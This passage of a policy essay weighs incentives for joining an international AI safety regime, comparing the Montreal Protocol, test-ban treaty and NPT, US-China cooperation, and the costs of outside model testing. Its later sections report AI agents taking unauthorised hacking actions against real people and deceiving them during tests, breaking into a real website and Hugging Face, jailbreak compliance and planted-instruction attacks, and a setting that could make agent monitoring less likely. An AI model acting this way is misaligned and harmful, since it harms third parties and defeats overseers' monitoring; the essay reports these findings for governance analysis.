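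Members never carried out the threat against electronics. In 1993 their technical experts advised that finding traces of CFCs in finished goods would cost far more than it was worth, and in many cases would be impossible. South Korea had already joined by then. A threatened penalty can evidently work before anyone knows whether it is practical, so its effect is easy to miss in a list of penalties actually imposed.

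The OECD concludes that nobody can completely separate the effects of the Fund and the trade ban, but it suggests that the Fund first brought in China and India, which together had almost 40% of the world's population. The market outside the agreement was then so small that the trade ban made joining worthwhile for practically everyone else. *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* recommended the same order, with rewards first and penalties later. The sequence also fits Barrett's and Nordhaus's view that full membership requires some penalty.

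Making aid conditional on ratification can also delay ratification, as a later dispute shows. In 1992 members added methyl bromide, a pesticide, to the list of controlled chemicals. Chinese farmers relied on it, and the Ministry of Agriculture and the state tobacco monopoly opposed ratifying the change. China needed aid to test whether the alternatives would work in its soils and climate, but apart from some early training and research projects, it could not get that aid until it ratified. It delayed ratifying for about ten years. A safety regime could avoid this problem by giving a hesitant government or company one full evaluation before asking it to commit to anything.

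The Fund also had the problem that Britain faced in 2026, when Britain's access to American models stopped. In December 1994 the Fund was nearly $10 million short of what it needed for eligible projects because donors had not paid on time. Some experts believed that rich countries lost interest once developing countries had ratified. Chinese officials responded by pushing to phase out the chemicals early, before the money ran out. The fear of losing the money sped up compliance, but only because the Fund was paying for a task that China could finish.

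The Protocol was also easier to join than its later reputation suggests. Developing countries did not have to freeze their use of CFCs until 1999. Between 1986 and 1994, China's use of CFCs and halons (related chemicals used in fire extinguishers) almost doubled, and India's nearly tripled, without either country breaking the rules. Substitutes were cheaper than industry had predicted. The Fund had to cover a modest and shrinking cost, which is much easier than paying a country to give up something it considers vital.

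### Monitoring data and the test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, prohibits all nuclear explosions. Its organisation in Vienna runs a network of about 300 monitoring stations. Different stations detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, and airborne radioactive material. Members receive the raw data and the organisation's analysis, along with training and sometimes equipment for their own data centres.

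The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. Tsunami warning centres also use its data to issue faster alerts, and scientists used it to follow radioactive material from the Fukushima accident in 2011. In 2017, its underwater sound recordings helped searchers look for the *San Juan*, a missing Argentine submarine. A country with few sensors of its own gains a lot from this data, and it gives up little by joining if it never planned to test a nuclear weapon.

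More than 180 countries have signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and most of them have ratified it. But the treaty takes effect only if 44 listed countries all ratify it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.

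The data gives the six signatories in that group almost no reason to ratify, because they already receive it for signing. In terms of the participation condition, this benefit is the same whether or not they ratify, so only the burdens of ratifying remain.

Reserving the earthquake data for countries that ratify would probably not help much, because the data does not address the holdouts' concerns. The United States has its own worldwide detection system. When the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999, opponents doubted that anyone could detect very small tests and that American weapons would stay reliable without testing. India objected that the treaty set no deadline for nuclear disarmament. Several governments are also waiting for a rival to ratify first.

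Cutting off the holdouts would also damage the network. The United States and Russia host more of its stations than any other countries, and they could stop sending data if they no longer received any. A club for sharing AI incident data would have the same problem, because the large developer it most wanted to pressure might also supply many of its best reports.

The monitoring network may still help the treaty by making governments more comfortable giving up testing, since they can expect to find out if a rival tests. Shared evaluations could give AI developers similar reassurance about their rivals, as Askell and colleagues suggested. But that reassurance depends on rivals taking part, and the last holdouts have still not joined the test ban.

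### Comparing the three offers

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Montreal Protocol | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | Nuclear training, equipment and trade | Money, technology and advice | Monitoring data and training |
| Could outsiders get it? | Often, through the IAEA or willing suppliers | Not the money | Countries that signed but did not ratify get all of it |
| Could the help do harm? | Yes, above all fuel-cycle help | Very little | Very little |
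| Penalty for staying out | Loss of some nuclear trade, mostly from the late 1970s | Ban on trade in CFCs and some products | None |
| Result | Nearly every country joined, but not India, Pakistan or Israel | Every country joined | Not in force |

The Montreal Protocol had the benefit that was easiest to limit to members, the technical help that was least dangerous to share, and the most effective penalty, so its success cannot show which of these mattered most. It also dealt with an easier problem, because governments could buy substitutes for CFCs but may feel that nothing can replace nuclear weapons.

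The Montreal Protocol's members kept dangerous goods and money from non-members and left trade in protective technology open. They discouraged exports of CFC-production technology to non-members but exempted equipment for recycling or destroying the chemicals and for developing alternatives. An AI regime built the same way would let anyone use its safety tools and put conditions on computing power, funding or market access.

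The Fund also matched the cost of joining, because it paid the expense that the treaty created for each factory. Safety tooling covers the cost of testing but not the cost of a delayed release. For a leading developer, it may therefore be more like the monitoring data, which is useful but has little to do with the reason for not joining.

### How AI researchers use these precedents

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from five sets of international security arrangements. One lesson is that agreements use shared benefits to encourage participation. In the paper's examples, the IAEA supports nuclear energy and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons helps countries with peaceful chemistry. The paper suggests that an AI agreement could promote beneficial research in a similar way.

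This fairly describes what the agreements offer, but it doesn't show that countries joined for those benefits. Two of the cited cases raise doubts. Syria accepted the chemical weapons ban in 2013, when the United States was threatening air strikes, and went on using the weapons. Members suspended its rights and privileges in 2021, but this did little to resolve the matter. The Biological Weapons Convention has 187 members even though its support office has only three full-time staff. Countries will join a treaty that gives them little practical help if it also requires little of them and nobody checks whether they comply. The Soviet Union was a member while it employed more than 50,000 people in a secret biological weapons programme.

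Wasil and colleagues emphasize verification more, and the nuclear case supports them. Help with peaceful nuclear technology is less risky when inspectors can see how the recipient uses it.

Belfield (2024) follows the nuclear model more closely in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor compliance and share the benefits of AI. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would allow large exports of the most advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. Belfield calls access to the chips both a carrot and a stick, and bases the agreement on Article III of the NPT, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries without IAEA safeguards.

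Belfield agrees with critics that a finished AI model is software, which nobody can count or lock up like uranium, but replies that training one takes huge data centres and scarce chips. Some parts of the chip supply chain have only one to three producers, while each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a country cannot stockpile enough to ignore the agreement for long. Belfield acknowledges that the argument would weaken if developers learned to train leading models with much less computing power or across many scattered sites.

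That is a reasonable defence of chips as an incentive, but a much weaker defence of safety tooling, most of which is the kind of software the critics had in mind. Belfield's plan includes help with skills and shared projects, but it relies on chips to make countries accept the rules.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Governments controlled most of what the older treaties offered. They paid into the Multilateral Fund, ran the monitoring stations and licensed nuclear exports. But private companies own the leading AI models and many of the best tests, so a government that promises access to them may be unable to provide it.

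Companies also had a clearer interest in the ozone agreement. DuPont, the largest American maker of CFCs, said in 1986 that it could sell alternatives in volume within about five years, given the right incentives. It could then profit from the phase-out. A frontier developer that gives its best tests to competitors has no obvious replacement product to sell them.

AI also changes much faster than the subjects of these treaties. The IAEA adopted its model agreement on inspections in the early 1970s, more than a decade after it was founded. New models can make even a test as hard as Zero Energy obsolete much sooner than its builders expect. If a treaty promised members a particular set of tests, those tests could be worthless by the time enough countries had ratified it.

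Members of the Montreal Protocol can bring forward the deadlines for chemicals already on its list, and the change binds all of them after six months without new ratifications. Adding a chemical takes a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. An AI regime could use the faster procedure to replace outdated tests and the slower one to add new duties. Six months would still be a long time to wait for a new test. Governments might also hesitate to join if others could tighten the rules so easily, although in practice the Protocol's members have made these changes by consensus.

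Smugglers built a serious illegal trade in CFCs, even though they had to carry them across borders. Copying of test software is harder to deal with, because a copy can reach an outsider in seconds and the club may never find out. Money does not have this problem, because a member that gives its grant away no longer has it.

The monitoring network seems a better model for a software club than the IAEA's equipment or the Fund's grants, because a country that lost access would keep its old records but would not receive data on the next explosion or tsunami. Membership in a club that tested each new AI model and quickly sent members the results would likewise stay valuable, even if old results leaked.

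## Could such an offer bring in China?

The monitoring data that comes with the test-ban treaty gave the United States little reason to ratify, because the country already had its own detection system. China is in a similar position on AI safety, since a Chinese company that wanted red-teaming would not have to ask a foreign government for it. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and other leading Chinese developers employ researchers who can test the companies' models. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory evaluates models for dangerous abilities. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes.

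The offer would also be riskier to make. The United States treats China as its main rival in AI, and anything that helps a Chinese laboratory test a model might help it build a better one. In September 2026 American officials were unwilling to let even British testers see new models until they had finished their own review. But a regime without China would leave out one of the only two countries with several developers near the frontier, and an accident in China could harm every member.

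### What can rivals share safely?

The danger of helping a rival depends on the kind of help. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led study, examines four kinds, using the United States and China as its main example. It assesses whether each could improve the world's most capable AI, help the rival catch up or pull ahead, reveal other secrets (such as weaknesses in a power grid), or give a hostile partner an opening to do harm.

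| Area | Examples | Main worries | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a developer used, or which data it trained a model on | Inspectors may learn about a data centre's security; a partner may hide a flaw in the tool | Less challenging |
| Protocols | Common safety frameworks, a shared definition of an AI incident | Governments may steer the rules to suit their own companies | Less challenging |
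| Infrastructure | Test software, shared computing power | A partner may use it to build stronger AI, or tamper with it | More challenging |
| Evaluation | Test sets, red-teaming, joint testing | Good testing techniques can improve a model; some tests reveal military secrets | More challenging |

Verification is well suited to cooperation between rivals because it usually confirms something the other side has already declared. Bucknall and colleagues compare it with the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let one another fly over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The worst risk is that a partner builds a hidden flaw into the verification tools that lets it pretend to comply. To counter this, they suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people who find faults. Protocols are also well suited to cooperation because they consist mostly of what both sides already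 know.

Evaluation is harder to share safely because testers try to bring out the most a model can do. Telling a model to think step by step, for example, helps testers find its limits, but it also improves the model's performance for anyone else who does it. A test for a dangerous ability can also help someone who wants that ability measure their progress. Joint tests may require each side to open its models and systems to the other.

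The paper leaves room for rivals to cooperate even in the two harder areas. Sharing software such as UK AISI's Inspect, or tests for false or biased content, probably reveals no secrets. But the paper rates only the risks of cooperation and leaves the benefits to later research. Anyone designing an incentive has to consider both, and what is safe to share tends to be less useful to the recipient. A protocol is safe to share with China largely because China already knows what is in it, so it gives China little reason to sign anything.

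### What could members offer China?

Basic test methods are safe to share, but China can get them already. Its evaluators can download Inspect and read the Network's guidance. They can also learn from American colleagues. Bucknall et al. find that American researchers have written more AI safety papers with partners in China than in any other foreign country since 2017. The tests that China might lack, such as those that draw on classified knowledge of weapons, are the ones Washington would refuse to share. That leaves a fairly narrow range of possible offers, such as research into why evaluations give unreliable results.

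Verification tools are more promising. If China were considering a limit on training very large models, it would want to know whether American companies were obeying the same limit. A reliable way to check could remove a reason for refusing, though it would not compensate China for accepting the limit. China would probably have to help design the tools, because it is unlikely to trust an American device that reports on its data centres. Bucknall and colleagues also argue for joint development, which would give both sides more confidence in the result.

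Incident alerts are the safest of the incentives that China might value. If an American developer learned that a criminal group was using AI agents against banks in several countries, warning Beijing would have little downside and could also protect American customers of Chinese banks. Alerts about a company's own failures are riskier. Developers already hesitate to share these with one another, and a report that reached a rival government could show it where to attack.

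Early access to models is the least likely offer. Washington would not want Chinese officials probing an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off, and Beijing would object to American officials doing the same. In a more realistic version, each country would run an agreed test on its own models at home and let the other confirm the result through what the paper calls verifiable audits. The methods for these audits are still immature.

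The inequality for deciding whether to reserve a tool for members favors giving it to China without requiring membership, provided that the tool makes China safer without making it much stronger. Suppose that reserving the tool raises the chance that China joins only from 5% to 8%, because China has its own testers. Even if Chinese membership is worth 50 to the other members, five times as much as the new member in the earlier example, their expected gain is only 1.5. If China would do them an expected harm of 3 without the tool, reserving it leaves them with an expected harm of 2.76, because there is a 92% chance that China stays out and goes without it.

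### Locks for nuclear weapons

The United States gave the Soviet Union something like this in the early 1960s, when it shared basic designs for permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation, usually by requiring a code. Bucknall and colleagues recount this from research by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for both countries. The early locks were also simple enough to explain without giving away secrets about the weapons.

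Washington does not seem to have asked for any commitment in return. The locks are therefore a good precedent for sharing safety technology with a rival, but a poor one for using it to persuade a rival to join a treaty.

Later American governments were less willing to share the locks. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Clinton administration had declined to share them with China in the early 1990s, and that the Bush administration had decided against sharing them with Pakistan after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In both cases officials feared that the other country would learn too much about American weapons from the technology. The locks had become more sophisticated since the 1960s, and engineers built them deep inside the warhead. American law was also an obstacle to sharing them with Pakistan. Pakistani officials, for their part, suspected that an American lock might contain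 a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. The United States instead gave Pakistan less sensitive help, including helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material.

AI safeguards differ in the same way. A Chinese developer can read that Anthropic screens conversations with separate classifiers and then build its own, which is like learning about the first locks. The nuclear classifier that Anthropic built with an American weapons agency is more like the later locks, because studying it might reveal what the agency considers dangerous. A Chinese company could also reasonably wonder whether American safety software contained a hidden fault. Publishing the code would reassure it, but outsiders could then use the software too, so it could no longer be reserved for members.

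### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

The US and Chinese governments have talked about AI for several years without exchanging safety help. They held a meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue on AI between their governments, according to People's Daily's *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place in September, during trade talks in the United States.

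Xi made a state visit to Washington later that month. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results, including a China-U.S. AI Dialogue on "risks and benefits related to AI" and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The Chinese text schedules the next exchange for November 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's version, which is almost the same but uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and has the exchange due "by" November.

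Neither version defines an incident, requires either government to report one, or offers shared tests, safety tools or access to models. The channel is easy to accept because it requires almost nothing of either government until something goes wrong, when it could be very useful. If an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese network, for example, officials could explain what had happened before anyone retaliated. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

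China accepted the dialogue and the channel without receiving any testing help, so its acceptance is not evidence that such help would attract it. Both came alongside a reciprocal tariff reduction worth $30 billion. There is no evidence that the tariff reduction secured the AI agreement, but the AI talks began within the trade talks, so negotiators already have a forum where they could exchange tariff concessions for agreements on AI.

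Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and put less in writing. They issued a joint statement with Vladimir Putin that covers reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war, but does not mention AI (Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026)). The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how this would work.

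The US and Chinese governments describe their aims quite differently. Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, said in October that the two should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts*, 2026). A commentary on the Chinese state news site 中国经济网, *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), proposed using the dialogue to improve risk assessment and share experience, which is fairly close to cooperating on evaluations. In November, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Beijing's language is more welcoming, but a government that is behind has good reasons to favour common rules and open access.

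China probably wants other things from the United States more than a test suite. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open after Shenzhen. Chips would be a much stronger inducement, but they would also make China's AI more powerful. Because Washington has restricted them since 2022, Beijing would probably see a new supply as the end of a punishment rather than a reward.

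### Testing Chinese models without an agreement

The United States can examine many Chinese models without offering anything, because their developers publish the weights. In September 2025 CAISI released an evaluation of three DeepSeek models that anyone could download. With a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure of the three complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow instructions planted by an attacker.

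CAISI published the results as part of a contest between the United States and China. Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented them as proof that American AI was ahead and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. DeepSeek could still learn from the findings, but a Chinese company would be less inclined to invite in testers whose government advertised the company's failures.

Chinese evaluators test American models too. A July 2025 risk analysis by Shanghai AI Laboratory covered models from both countries. But the leading American developers keep the weights of their best models private, so Chinese testers can learn little more than a customer could. The two countries are testing each other's models separately, and there is no public sign of a joint test.

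The United States has less reason to bargain when it can download the weights of Chinese models, but an agreement could still give American testers more access. They could test a model before its release, when the developer can still change it, and learn how the developer trained it. They could also examine models that Chinese companies keep closed.

Releasing a model openly also makes safety help less valuable to its developer. UK AISI spent months helping OpenAI strengthen the safeguards around its models. That help worked because OpenAI runs the models on its own computers. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's filters and retrain it to comply with dangerous requests. A Chinese company that released its models openly could use the same help to protect only the version it ran itself.

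### Competing offers to other countries

China and the United States also compete for influence with countries aligned with neither. China proposed WAICO in July 2025, after several years of offering poorer countries training in AI. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on building AI capacity, which more than 140 countries co-sponsored. That September, China published an action plan that presented AI as something every country should share in and promised ten training courses and workshops by the end of 2025, mainly for developing countries. These offers do not appear to require recipients to test models or regulate developers.

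The American alternative is Pax Silica, a partnership on the supply chains behind AI. Its first declaration, from December 2025, commits members to "mutual prosperity, technological progress, and economic security", as quoted in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. By June 2026 it had more than 20 supporters. *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the United States was offering them $50 million in foreign assistance, a platform called Pax Pass to ease the movement of AI supply chain products, and a training programme with Stanford University. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge, emphasised growth over restrictions.

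In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration and agreed to treat the protection of critical supply chains as a shared task (Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026)). The partners were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. A report on a Chinese finance site, 金融界's *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》* (2026), describes five planned working groups, none of which is about testing AI models. They cover policies that favour innovation, the use of AI in important industries, cooperation on supply chains, supply chain security centres, and the security and resilience of technology.

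The same report quotes the Chinese foreign ministry as replying that AI belongs to all humanity and that countries should not form closed groups along ideological lines. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of "building an exclusive small circle". The Americans would answer that they are reducing their dependence on a supplier that might use that dependence against them. Joining can also be unpopular at home. Maxwell's *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a proposed Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields.

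India has never joined the Network but signed the San Francisco Declaration, perhaps because supply chains and investment matter more to it than shared testing.

Rivalry between the two groups should lead both to offer more. Whether it also weakens commitments depends on how far their offers overlap. Suppose a government values membership of a safety regime at 6 and puts the burden of its duties at 4, so it gains 2 by joining. If a rival body then offers half of those benefits, such as training and test software, with no duties attached, the regime adds only 3 to what the government can get elsewhere. That is less than the burden of the duties, so the government takes the rival's help and stays out. To win it back, the regime would have to add benefits that the rival cannot match, or ask for less. Asking for less costs no money, so it will often be the easier choice.

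WAICO and Pax Silica have both attracted members without asking much of them on safety. This fits the prediction, but neither began as a safety regime, so their growth doesn't show that competition made them lower their safety demands.

Rivals have sometimes agreed not to undercut each other. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the United States, the Soviet Union and five other suppliers began to set common conditions for nuclear exports. They could still compete for customers, but no buyer could escape the basic safeguards by turning to the other side. Washington and Beijing could try the same with AI. For example, both could require any government that receives advanced models or computing power to protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Neither would have to join the other's regime or share its best tests. The rules would be a protocol, one of the two areas where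 Bucknall and colleagues think rivals can cooperate more easily. China would also have its own reason to accept the rules, since a stolen American model could be used against Chinese banks as easily as American ones.

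## Do the benefits outweigh the competitive costs of joining?

If every supplier imposed the same rules, buyers could not avoid them by switching suppliers. AI developers have no such common rules, so a company that accepts outside testing takes on costs that an untested rival avoids. The participation condition is met only if the benefits exceed those costs. OpenAI and Anthropic have described real gains from government testing but have not published what it cost them.

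### How long does testing take?

Delay could be the largest cost, because a frontier model may lead its rivals for only a few months. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen lists how long developers gave outside testers before release. The list draws on company documents and comes from AI-assisted research that the blogger spot-checked.

| Model | Launch | Tester | Time with the model |
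|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Other sources give similar figures. One entry in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) names at least nine outside testers, none of whom had continuous access for longer than two to three weeks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that access rarely begins more than a few weeks before launch. The EU's Code of Practice calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. But *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week.

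These figures measure how long testers had access to a model, not how long testing delayed its launch. Nobody has published figures on how often outside testing delays a launch, or by how much.

The individual cases suggest that developers rarely delay launches for external evaluations. Apollo Research decided it would need much more time to develop its experiments on Claude Opus 4.6 and gave no formal assessment. Anthropic released the model anyway. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 although UK AISI had not been able to verify that the final safeguards worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI relied instead on red-teaming campaigns it had organised itself.

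Longer delays have come from outside testing agreements. In June 2026, in a government review separate from any such agreement, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would hold back its newest model for six weeks, perhaps longer, to strengthen its safeguards. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company has accepted "costly delays" to both commercial release and internal use.

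An outside test could cause a delay like Anthropic's by finding a serious fault. Counting all of that time as a disadvantage of joining would be misleading, because without the test the company would have released the model with the fault.

### Secrets, weaknesses and accidents

A tester with deep access can learn things a competitor would like to know. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out that someone who can see the probability a model gives each possible next word may be able to work out details of its size and design. Evaluators who work for several companies could also unintentionally carry know-how between them. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely, but there is no published leak rate.

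A dispute at OpenAI shows that secrecy can cause trouble even when nobody publicly accuses the testers of leaking. On 9 October 2026, the company confirmed it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* notes that OpenAI's statement was a reply to a letter the three had published the day before.

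The researchers accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak wrote that the company cited how he communicated with METR as the reason. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni was careful to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI has not said what information was involved, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. If OpenAI is right, working with outsiders may have given employees more chances to mishandle secrets. But if the researchers' account is correct, other employees may become less candid with evaluators, which would make the tests less useful to the company. The three researchers also wrote that they feared the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

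Testers may also find faults that a company would rather keep quiet. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor its AI agents. One discovery was that changing a single setting could mislabel the agents' activity and make monitoring much less likely. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first "embedded assessment" at a frontier developer, meaning that outside evaluators get access similar to that of the developer's own employees.

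A written record of such faults can end up in court. An American judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock, Williams and colleagues warn that voluntary assessments may create legal and reputational risks for well-intentioned companies while shielding those that refuse to take part. But a company that avoids testing still has its faults. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", which is probably much worse than an embarrassing report.

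The demands on staff and computing power look modest by comparison. METR's later investigation at OpenAI, with the research group Redwood Research, involved six days on site. A company has to vet evaluators, lend them secure computers and assign staff to answer their questions, which is harder for a small one with few engineers to spare. The computing can be very cheap, as UK AISI's Zero Energy tests showed.

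Relying on a foreign evaluator creates a political risk for companies as well as for the evaluator's government. OpenAI and Anthropic were able to launch new models in September 2026 despite American restrictions on sharing them with UK AISI, because the British tests were voluntary. If a safety regime had required those tests, the companies would have had to postpone their launches, break the regime's rules or defy the White House.

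Testing can also go wrong. In July 2026 UK AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute stopped all the runs within an hour of a security alert and has found no evidence of resulting harm. But the alert came three days after the behaviour began, because nothing was monitoring the exercise itself as it ran.

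UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, which was normal practice. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. The institute has since begun restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and checking that its tasks are solvable.

A private testing firm, Irregular, had a similar accident. It mistakenly gave OpenAI's models internet access, and they broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional company in the exercise, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*. A source told Axios that the companies involved had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards.

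Accidents like these embarrass the developer even if the tester made the mistake, and a worse one could lead to lawsuits. But they also revealed behaviour that developers needed to know about. UK AISI had never seen agents so clearly try to deceive real people without being told to.

### One company's decision

As an invented example, suppose a company estimates that outside testing has a 20% chance of preventing a $50 million loss, which makes testing worth $10 million on average. Testing would delay the launch by a week, which would cost $8 million, and staff time would cost another $1 million. It would also carry a 1% chance of a leak that would cost $300 million, or $3 million on average. The total cost is $12 million, so the company would lose $2 million on average by joining.

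If the testers work while the company prepares for launch and delay the release by only two days, the delay costs about $2.3 million and the total cost falls to about $6.3 million. Joining then gains the company about $3.7 million. With these figures, testing pays for itself if it delays the launch by no more than about five days.

The company may be no more willing to join if its rivals are tested too. Suppose that $5 million of the weekly cost is business that goes to rivals with earlier launches, and $3 million is revenue the company loses by launching late whatever its rivals do. If only the company waits a week, it loses the full $8 million. If everyone waits, it loses only $3 million, but it also gives up the $5 million it could have taken from its rivals by staying out while they waited, so joining still costs it $8 million.

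| The company's gain or loss ($ million) | Rivals untested | Rivals tested |
|---|---|---|
| Joins, testing takes a week | −2.0 | 3.0 |
| Stays out | 0 | 5.0 |
| Joins, testing takes two days | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| Stays out | 0 | 1.4 |

If testing takes a week, the company is $5 million better off when its rivals are tested, whether or not it joins. Joining still costs it $2 million relative to staying out, because an untested company could now overtake all the others. Yet if all the companies joined, each would be $3 million better off than if none did.

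As in the ten-state example, the companies could solve this problem by agreeing that nobody is bound until all have signed. Each company would then choose between $3 million and nothing. Customers could also solve it by avoiding untested models once most developers had accepted testing. If testing takes only two days, the company should join regardless of what its rivals do.

This calculation depends on numbers nobody has measured. A company that thought testing had a 24% chance of preventing the loss, instead of 20%, would break even with a week's delay, and two sensible executives could easily disagree by that much.

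### Who gains most, and who gives up most?

Leading companies lose the most from any delay and have the most valuable secrets. They already employ good testers, but joining can give them knowledge that only governments have and an independent check that customers may trust. On present terms, joining is probably worthwhile for them, since the tests fit around their launch dates and they can ignore the findings. That could easily change if testers could hold up a release while rivals remained free to launch.

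A leading company that already accepts delays would benefit more from rules that bind its rivals. Johnson reports that Amodei wants Congress to consider letting CAISI decide when developers must pause. Anthropic would give up less than a rival with no plans to pause. The company also hopes that its example will lead others to call for a larger halt.

Trailing companies have more to gain from the services because they tend to have fewer testers and, judging by Gray Swan's competition, more to learn from attacks on other companies' models. A week's delay may also cost them less revenue. But a company trying to catch up may be the most tempted to save time on safety, and setting up an assessment takes more of its engineers' attention. If the regime keeps the paperwork light, a trailing company that wants to be careful would probably gain more on balance than any other developer.

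The balance is worse for open-weight developers, which let anyone download their models. Testing before release especially benefits the public, because nobody can recall a downloaded model. But if testers find a dangerous ability, better safeguards will not help much, and the only reliable remedy may be to retrain the model or keep it private. Leaks matter less to these developers because they are about to publish the weights anyway, though they may still want to protect their training data and methods. They have little commercial reason to join unless customers, insurers or the law would hold them responsible for misuse.

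For states with capable institutes, whether joining is worthwhile depends largely on how many frontier developers they have. Britain and Singapore contribute skilled staff and gain influence over shared methods, and Britain also gets early access to foreign models. Rules on frontier developers would restrict few companies in either country. The United States would have to ask its most valuable companies to accept delays and share secrets, in return for help that CAISI and the companies can mostly supply themselves. Joining a demanding regime is therefore worthwhile for Britain but doubtful for the United States unless China accepts the same limits.

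States without an institute need the help most. Those with no frontier developers can promise to regulate them at almost no cost, but monitoring an ambitious agreement would be harder. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects small countries to hesitate over the expense of monitoring, which is large relative to their economies, partly because they have less intelligence infrastructure to build on. States without an institute can already get published tests and findings without joining, so membership is clearly worthwhile for them if it brings trained staff and expert advice at a subsidised price, but not if it mainly brings more documents.

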